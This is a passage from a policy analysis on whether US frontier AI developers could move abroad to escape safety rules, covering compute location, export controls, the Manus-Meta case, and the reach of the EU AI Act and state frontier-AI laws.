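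BASF also had an established site in North Carolina. Similarly, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where OpenAI occupies more than a million square feet. Both also have offices in other countries, but a sales office would help a company move much less than a research laboratory would. To judge how well prepared either company is to move, we would need to know how many researchers work at each office.

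A developer's code and model weights are the easiest things to move. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They are stored as files, so a company can copy them to another country over the internet more easily than BASF could move its European crops, and it can keep using the originals at home.

A frontier developer needs chips both to run its models and to keep training new ones. A company that moved abroad with its staff and weights but could not get enough compute would soon fall behind.

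### Where the compute is

About 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate draws on customs records and includes chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined 500 systems and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The two methods are quite different, so their close agreement on the American share makes it more credible.

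New construction is unlikely to change this soon. North America accounted for 80 per cent of the planned power of giant data centres proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Companies may never build some of these. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists only sites where construction has started, and its five largest are all in the United States.

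Epoch AI measures these sites by the electrical power available to their computers. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, with about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so either site could be the larger.

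Few countries could easily supply this much power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares 30 gigawatts, the upper end of its forecast for all American AI data centres by late 2027, with the electricity generated in five countries. One company would need much less. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so the last column shows Epoch AI's percentages scaled down to six gigawatts.

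| Country | 30 gigawatts as a share of electricity generation | 6 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| United States | 5% | 1% |
| Japan | 25% | 5% |
| France | 50% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 18% |

Japan, and perhaps France, could therefore supply enough electricity for one frontier AI developer, though either country would have to find the power within a few years. Britain would struggle to do so unless it built new power stations. A company could divide its data centres between several countries, but it would then have to deal with several governments.

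### Rebuilding abroad

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and take around two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 faster, in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years, and Quartz (2026) reports that Colossus 2 was on course to reach a gigawatt within 12 months. Developers achieved these times in the United States, with American power companies and suppliers, so a foreign site might take longer.

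OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Replacing that capacity would have cost roughly $60 billion to $84 billion, depending on how much of the 1.9 gigawatts went to cooling and other overheads. That is around 2,000 times the $33 million that BASF planned to invest in North Carolina.

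OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so OpenAI would not have to find all this money at once. Anthropic uses chips belonging to Amazon and Google, and has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A foreign data centre company could likewise build a site and rent it to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The industry could therefore probably raise the money for a site abroad if investors trusted the destination.

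Existing data centres also tie a company to a country for less time than their cost suggests. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company tripled its capacity every year and put all the new capacity abroad, two thirds of the total would be abroad after one year and eight ninths after two, even if it shipped no chips out of the United States.

The hardware also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, in two years a data centre that equals today's record will have only about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site.

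This gradual route is the strongest reason to think that compute will not keep companies in the United States forever. But a company would have to start well before it wanted to leave, and the sites now under construction suggest that frontier AI developers are not doing so on a large scale. A company that left suddenly and lost its American compute would be in a much worse position. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and if the company that left took two years to rebuild, a rival growing at that rate would increase its computing power sixteenfold in the meantime.

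### Moving the staff and renting American data centres

A company could avoid most of this expense by moving its staff abroad and continuing to rent data centres in the United States. The distance would add little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Researchers can also work far from the chips. Anthropic's staff in San Francisco already use data centres in Indiana and Tennessee.

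Leaving would be much cheaper if an AI company moved only its staff, similar to how BASF moved its headquarters but kept laboratories in Europe. This option weakens the argument that AI companies cannot relocate because data centres are too heavy to move.

But the company would still find it hard to escape an American conduct rule on training. The United States could apply the rule to training in an Indiana data centre even if someone in Paris started it. A rule that covered only companies with American headquarters would be easier to avoid, but Congress could close that gap by regulating the data centres' owners. Redwood Research similarly argues that the government can still reach a company that relies on American cloud providers.

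A company could also keep its staff in California and train its models in foreign data centres. It would then avoid a rule that covered only data centres in the United States, but not one that covered American companies wherever they trained. The foreign data centre might also have an American owner, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

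### Could the US government stop a company from leaving?

Redwood Research argues that the US president could, and probably would, stop a frontier AI developer from leaving. The argument relies mainly on two laws, one that covers the developer's chips and another that could block transfers of its money and intellectual property.

The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which control the export of sensitive goods and technology. Redwood Research says the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. Moving a company's own chips to its own new data centre abroad would count as an export, because the regulations define exports to include sending or taking an item out of the country, even without a sale.

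Redwood Research argues that the president could stop a company from moving its money and intellectual property abroad under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company that moved without any chips would still have to lease foreign offices, hire foreign staff and use foreign banks. The president could block those dealings, and people who defied the order could go to prison.

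The president can use the Act only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. A company could argue that its own decision to leave San Francisco is not a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects a broad interpretation, under which the threat would be powerful AI ending up beyond American control. The Act also exempts informational materials, such as publications and films, and a company might claim that model weights qualify.

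Redwood Research's precedents are also imperfect. The government has used export controls to restrict sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and emergency powers to restrict American investment in chips abroad. Neither measure stopped an American company from moving its own business. Courts have also ruled against President Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. Redwood Research considers that ruling very different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. The distinction is reasonable, but we still don't know how a court would treat an order that kept a company in the country.

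A secret departure looks impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it, and Redwood Research says that smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier AI developer would need millions. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China by the end of 2025, or nearly 40 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the time. But those smugglers probably supplied many buyers over several years, while a well-known company leaving in secret would have to move everything at once.

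A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research accepts that the government probably could not stop individual employees from leaving with their private money. But it expects such a company to lose its competitive position, because the government could pressure chip makers and international banks to refuse its business. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The US government would therefore need to influence only a few suppliers.

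### Doubts about the argument

Some readers of the essay doubted that the government would use these powers. One pointed out that the Trump administration had been allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China, and that companies were already building data centres in the Middle East. The author accepted this as weak evidence against the argument, but replied that chip sales bring profits to American companies and can make other countries dependent on American technology, while a developer's departure would do neither. The government can also stop chip sales later, but would struggle to make a company return.

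Another reader thought that model weights were not under export control. The Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, as part of a wider rule that the Trump administration dropped that May. The president could presumably impose similar controls again, but a company could copy its weights abroad beforehand, and the government could not undo that. Redwood Research's claim that moving intellectual property "would be illegal" therefore seems to depend on the president acting before the company does.

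The same reader argued that in two years or more, the location of new chips will matter and the location of today's hardware will not. The growth figures support this, and it is a good objection to the claim that American data centres keep companies from moving abroad. It does not answer the claim about suppliers, because a company building abroad would still need chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software.

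Another objection was that the US government doesn't object when American researchers join foreign companies such as Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers. The author agreed that people can leave, but expected the government to react more strongly to a mass departure than to a gradual one. A gradual loss of researchers may therefore be the form of relocation that the government is least likely to stop, and the one most like a stem cell scientist taking a job in Cambridge.

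Some readers thought companies would stay even if they were free to go. One cited figures showing that American start-ups received $340 billion of venture capital in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Another doubted that any country was both rich enough to support a frontier AI developer and independent enough to resist American pressure. The author suggested that many countries might be suitable if the developer could get financing, and named Saudi Arabia as a possible example.

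Redwood Research makes a strong case that the government could make a sudden, open departure extremely costly. The case is weaker for a gradual move, especially one made before the rule exists. The argument also depends on the government wanting to keep the company. A president who disliked a safety law passed by Congress might be reluctant to punish companies for fleeing it, but could still want AI to stay in America for military reasons.

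### Moves that export controls would not stop

None of these powers would stop a developer from moving between US states. If California required affirmative safety and Texas did not, a company could move its headquarters to Texas without exporting anything, and keep its investors and rented data centres. Stem cell scientists also moved between states more readily than between countries, so a state conduct rule would probably be much easier to escape than a federal one.

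The American export controls that Redwood Research describes also would not stop a company from moving to the United States. Suppose Britain banned the training of certain models. Google could move researchers from London to California and train the models in American data centres. This would resemble BASF's move much more than an American company leaving for Europe would, because Google already has staff and a site in California, and its main partners and equipment are in the United States. Britain might try to stop the move.

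### Manus and the Chinese government

Manus is probably the best-documented case of an AI company changing country for political or regulatory reasons. It sells an AI agent, developed by the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. After a $75 million funding round in May 2025 led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

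China Money Network says the company moved to get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, so safety rules had little to do with the decision. Fintech News Singapore describes a broader trend of Chinese AI start-ups moving to Singapore to find foreign capital and customers and to operate outside Chinese regulation.

Reports disagree about how much of Manus moved to Singapore. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* says that its headquarters and core team went there. But IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, says its development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. If that is right, the move was closer to a change of legal address than a relocation. Chinese officials call this practice "Singapore washing".

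Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the AI startup Manus for about $2 billion, and completed the purchase in early 2026. By March, around 100 Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. Chinese regulators had been reviewing the sale since January, and in March they restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to reverse it, as the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported.

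*Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026) reports that the Chinese government feared promising AI companies would move their technology and staff to the United States. According to IBTimes UK, the government claimed authority over the sale because Chinese teams had built the product in China, even though Manus was registered in Singapore. The Decoder quotes a person briefed on the order blocking the sale, who told the Financial Times that it was mainly meant to warn against similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with President Trump.

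Even if China's order blocking the Meta deal was meant only as a warning, its effects went further. In August 2026 Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again (eNCA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026). In July, Dina had reported that the Chinese company Tencent had been in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (*Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026). By October Manus was competing in China again after a $500 million restart (Yu, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, 2026). That does not necessarily mean that its employees had moved back.

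The case of Manus, an AI company, offers some support for both sides of the argument. Manus moved its headquarters out of China within months, and the Chinese government did not stop it at the time. But the government was still able to reverse the company's sale about a year later, which suggests that it still had power over Manus after the move.

The comparison with frontier AI developers is limited because Manus was a small company selling an agent and did not need gigawatts of compute to train frontier models. China also restricted the founders' travel, while Redwood Research does not claim that the US government could keep individual employees in the country. China's response still shows that at least one government cares enough about AI companies to undo a completed $2 billion deal.

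The response may also change where founders start their companies. IBTimes UK quoted Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as saying founders would learn that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some might start elsewhere, and China would then lose research without any company moving.

### Trait by trait

The table lists the eight traits from the comparison of stem cell laboratories with BASF, each in the form that makes moving abroad easier or more attractive. The verdicts apply to frontier AI developers based in the United States.

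| Trait that favours moving | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have to move | Unknown | The companies have thousands of staff, but it is unclear how many they need to train a frontier model |
| Equipment is cheap to replace | Not shared | Replacing OpenAI's 2025 capacity would cost at least $60 billion |
| Money can go anywhere | Shared | The companies spend private money, as BASF did, though the government might block transfers |
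| Important partners are abroad | Not shared | The main cloud providers are American |
| The company already has research sites abroad | Shared by Google, unknown for OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the size of the other companies' foreign research teams is unclear |
| Customers are easier to serve from abroad | Not shared | Distance makes little difference to users |
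| The law allows the company to leave | Unknown | The president has broad powers, but nobody has tested them on a departing AI company |
| There is no good alternative at home | Unknown | It depends on whether developers could meet the rule, and on whether moving to another state would avoid it |

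## Would moving free an AI developer from safety rules?

Moving would free a developer from very little in the current AI safety laws if it kept selling its models where they apply. The European Union's AI Act and the state laws of New York and Illinois cover models offered there, even if they were trained elsewhere. A rule requiring proof of safety before training would be much easier to escape, but none of these laws contains one. Nobody appears to have documented a frontier AI developer moving its research because of an AI safety law, although some developers have delayed or withheld products in Europe.

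### What brings a developer under each law

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with the strictest for those it classes as carrying systemic risk. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act's coverage depends on a connection to the EU market. The Act covers a company that places a model on that market, wherever the company is, and can also cover an AI system if people in the EU use its output. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so a French developer that moved to California and kept its European customers would keep its existing duties and gain this one.

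The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. It therefore mostly regulates market access, and a European laboratory that never released its model might have no obligations under it.

The text of California's law, SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition does not require the company or its computers to be in California. The state's courts could enforce the law only against a company with some connection to California, but an office or customers there would probably be enough. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, he wrote of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

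New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate. Illinois SB 315 has the same reach, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law therefore covers a Texas company that offers its model to New Yorkers, but apparently not one that trains its model in Texas and never offers it in New York.

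| Law | What triggers it | Does it bind a developer based elsewhere? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Placing a model on the EU market | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The text makes no exception for location | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | Yes, if it offers the model there | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
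| Illinois SB 315 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in the state | Yes, if it offers the model there | Disclosure from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, a different category from general-purpose models, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

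Congress could still override the state laws. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law, as Abiri notes.

None of these laws requires developers to show that their models are safe. The state laws mainly require disclosure, and their heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York comes closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include any evidence that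 the model is safe.

Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does. The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law. A company could pass by following its own framework, even if that framework was too weak to make its models safe.

### What a move would save

Suppose a developer spends K a year on complying with a country's rules. If it moves abroad but still sells in that country, it will have to go on paying a share of this, r, because some duties follow the product into the market. It then pays rK and saves (1 − r)K. Moving also has a cost, M, which the company can spread over the years it expects to benefit. The net saving is:

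(1 − r)K − M

The figures in this table are invented. Compliance costs $100 million a year in each case, and moving costs the equivalent of $60 million a year.

| Kind of rule | r | Saved on compliance | Net result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access rule | 0.95 | $5 million | −$55 million |
| Mixture of the two | 0.6 | $40 million | −$20 million |
| Rule on training itself | 0 | $100 million | +$40 million |

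Under the market-access rule, the developer saves only the 5 per cent of its compliance spending that depended on where it was based, so moving costs more than it saves. Under the rule on training, it saves all of its compliance spending, because the rule doesn't apply to training done abroad. With these figures, moving saves money overall only if r is below 0.4.

The developer could also stop selling in the country. If P is its yearly profit there before compliance costs, it would give up P and save rK, the part of those costs that came with the product. Withdrawing is worthwhile only when rK is greater than P. Under the market-access rule in the table, a company that earned $50 million a year in the country would withdraw its product to save $95 million, while one that earned $500 million would comply. Neither would have a reason to move its laboratory. A very demanding market-access rule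 therefore pushes a developer towards withholding products, and the pressure to relocate comes from rules on training.

Estimates of the real value of K vary widely. Yew and colleagues cite one estimate that complying with the EU Act costs up to €400,000 per AI system or model, and another that it adds up to 17 per cent to development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17 per cent would be $170 million. Neither estimate seems intended for a model that expensive, so both may be far off.

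Even the higher figure is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a developer would need to rebuild its data centres abroad. Moving only the staff would be much cheaper, but if r is close to 1, the developer would save almost nothing by moving. The state penalties are smaller still, so a company that objected to the state laws would pay less to break them than to leave the country. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

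Yew and colleagues doubt that the EU has closed every gap. They expect companies to look for ways around the Act that stay within its wording, such as distancing their models from the EU market, claiming the research exemption, or adding a human reviewer so that a system no longer counts as autonomous. They compare this with seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to create crops that fell outside the EU's GM rules. The comparison is imperfect, because breeders were using radiation long before those rules existed, but it shows how a company can try to move its product out of a law's scope without moving its laboratory. A developer might similarly train a model just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California partly guards against this by counting later fine-tuning towards the total and requiring an annual review of the definition from 2027.

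### Proof before training or internal use

The calculation assumes that a developer can comply if it spends enough. If a country demanded proof of safety before training, and nobody knew how to provide it, K would be the value of the models the developer could not build. Suppose those models were worth $5 billion a year and moving cost the equivalent of $2 billion a year. With r at 0, the developer would gain $3 billion a year by leaving, unless its government stopped it. Moving might therefore be worthwhile under a ban even if it cost far more than complying with a disclosure law.

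A country could try to raise r by applying the same demand to imports. It could refuse to admit any model, wherever it was trained, unless the developer had shown before training that it would be safe. Governments already do something similar with imported meat, which they accept only from slaughterhouses that meet their standards. A developer that moved abroad would still have to provide the proof or lose its customers in the country it left.

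This works only for models that the developer wants to sell there. Anderljung and colleagues note that a company may never release some models widely and may instead use them to develop intellectual property that it sells in another form. A developer could train a model abroad, have it design a drug or a better AI model, and export only the result. They also note that before a model is released, thieves could steal it, and companies use it internally and test it with outside workers. In each case, a dangerous model could do harm before a regulator who controlled only the market had any reason to examine it.

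California and New York require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. If a Texas company sold one model to New Yorkers and kept a more powerful one for its own researchers, New York's law would cover the first but apparently not the second. California's law might cover both if the company had an office or customers in California, because its definition has no location requirement.

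Supporters of affirmative safety may care more about the model that stays in Texas, and only a conduct rule could cover it. Such a rule would have the same limit as Britain's licences for embryo research, which bind only people who work in Britain.

### Attaching rules to the models people use

Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that rules should apply to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. They cite earlier research on the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow Californian or EU rules even in places where no law requires it. A company may find it simpler to make one version of a product that meets the strictest important standard than to make several. If that happened with AI, a rule for a large market could improve models far outside it.

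They suggest adding a development licence if models could cause large-scale harm. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before training. The licence would cover the unreleased models that the market rule misses, but developers could avoid it by training elsewhere. Their proposal therefore reduces the incentive to relocate but doesn't remove it, and that incentive is greatest where the development licence is hardest to get.

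Market rules also give small countries less power than large ones. A developer would probably do a lot of extra work to keep 450 million European customers, but it might withdraw from a country of five million that had an unusual rule, because P would be small and complying might take about as much work.

This is one side of a trade-off that Lancieri describes between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If governments leave gaps between their rules, companies can choose the most convenient place to operate. If every government applies its own rule to any company selling in its market, companies cannot escape the rules by moving, but they may have to satisfy many different standards. Suppose ten countries each require a safety report that costs $10 million. The developer pays $10 million if they all accept the same report, but $100 million if each requires a different one, in which case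 it may leave some of the smaller markets.

Lancieri thinks these pressures may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. But governments also use AI regulation to help their own industries, and Lancieri expects this to push countries towards isolation.

American states have so far avoided much of the fragmentation by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. Where the laws differ, a developer can often follow the strictest. California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company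 can report within 72 hours in all three. All three laws also require it to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These similarities are encouraging for harmonisation, but Illinois and California are not competing for military or economic dominance, as the United States and China are.

### What companies said and did

OpenAI's best-known warning about regulation came in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Reuters headlined its report "OpenAI May Leave the EU if Regulations Bite". OpenAI did its research in San Francisco, so leaving the EU would have meant withdrawing ChatGPT from European customers rather than moving its research. Two days later, Altman said the company had no plans to leave. The EU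 later passed the Act, and OpenAI continued to offer its products there.

In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned about its Chinese competitors, describing "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri reports. It also warned that China could benefit from regulatory arbitrage if American states passed their own AI laws. On this view, research would shift to China without any American company moving, because American developers would have to comply with rules that their Chinese rivals could ignore. A market-access rule would address part of this complaint, since Chinese companies would have to meet it to sell to Americans, but it would not affect what they built for customers in China.

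Predictions of relocation were more common in the dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to develop and used a certain amount of computing power. Its harshest critics argued that it could push AI development into other states, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Others feared that open-source development, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use and modify, would move to other countries, including China. Google and Meta wrote to the bill's sponsor with concerns, and Anthropic opposed the version then under discussion. OpenAI said that legal uncertainty could slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks.

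According to the same report, the bill would have bound companies that were based in California or did business there. If so, a company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers, so the prediction that companies would leave is less convincing. The critics had a better argument about liability. They said that developers would have to legally promise that their models were safe before releasing them. That requirement is much closer to affirmative safety than anything in the current state laws, and a start-up that could not take on the legal risk might never have been founded.

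Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody found out whether companies would have left California because of it. He then convened a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 a year after the veto, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Their staying is a weak test of the predictions, because SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have and had been in effect for less than a year by December 2026. Companies may also have decided to put new laboratories elsewhere without saying why.

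OpenAI has since asked for stricter national rules, calling in September 2026 for mandatory safety regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company planning to move to avoid such rules would be unlikely to ask for them. But a federal law would also bind OpenAI's American competitors and might replace state laws that OpenAI dislikes, so the request may be partly self-interested.

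Companies have been more willing to delay or withhold products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that EU regulation was too unpredictable for it to release its next models for handling both images and text there. When it released them that September, the licence excluded companies based in the EU and individuals living there. Meta did not close its Paris AI research laboratory, which it has had since 2015, when it withheld the models.

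These disputes were about personal data, and Meta said it was not objecting to the AI Act. They are still evidence of how AI companies respond to a market-access rule they find too difficult or uncertain. Google and Meta kept products out of the market for a time but left their research where it was, which is consistent with the calculation. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and both companies had large businesses in Europe that gave them good reasons to stay.

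### Could AI follow the path of GM crops?

BASF's experience suggests that a closed market can reduce research even when moving would not free a company from any rules. BASF gave up its European crops because it did not expect to sell them, although its laboratory work remained legal. It also moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business closer to its American customers. The calculation above includes only the burden of the rules, not the attraction of customers elsewhere.

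The same could happen with AI if a government required proof of safety before release and took years to assess it. Abiri writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. At that pace, if the EU took two years to approve each new model, a developer would probably lose any advantage its model had while it waited. Amflora's long wait gave a starch company time to breed its own alternative, and an AI developer could lose its customers much faster.

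Developers might then stop preparing their newest models for Europe. Teams that adapted the models for European hospitals or law firms would have little to do, and companies would hire for that work in countries where they could sell the results. European start-ups would suffer most, because they tend to find their first customers at home. This would happen without any law forbidding research, and possibly without any company publicly leaving Europe. Applications for GM field trials in the EU fell in much the same way after 1998.

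The main reply is that people want AI much more than Europeans wanted GM food. Many shoppers saw no benefit to themselves in a GM crop and worried about eating it, whereas hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use chatbots. More money is also at stake. BASF expected Amflora to bring in at most €30 million a year, while a company has to bring in more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer under the American state laws. Developers therefore have more reason to go through a slow approval process, and governments would face complaints from voters and businesses if the process kept popular products out.

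This is a good reason to doubt that a major market would stay closed to AI for more than a decade. But Europeans could want AI without needing one company's newest model. If they could keep using last year's approved version or a local competitor's product, they might hardly notice the difference, and would put less pressure on their governments. People may also enjoy using chatbots and still want strict rules for the most powerful models. And demand would not help a developer prove something that nobody knows how to prove, though it might persuade a government to accept weaker evidence.

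AI development also depends less on local customers than crop development does, because it does not require testing in local fields. If Britain banned the sale of AI models but not their training, Google would lose British sales but would still have its DeepMind researchers in London to build models for the rest of the world, just as BASF kept scientists in Ghent and Berlin. Google would have a much stronger reason to move them if Britain restricted training.
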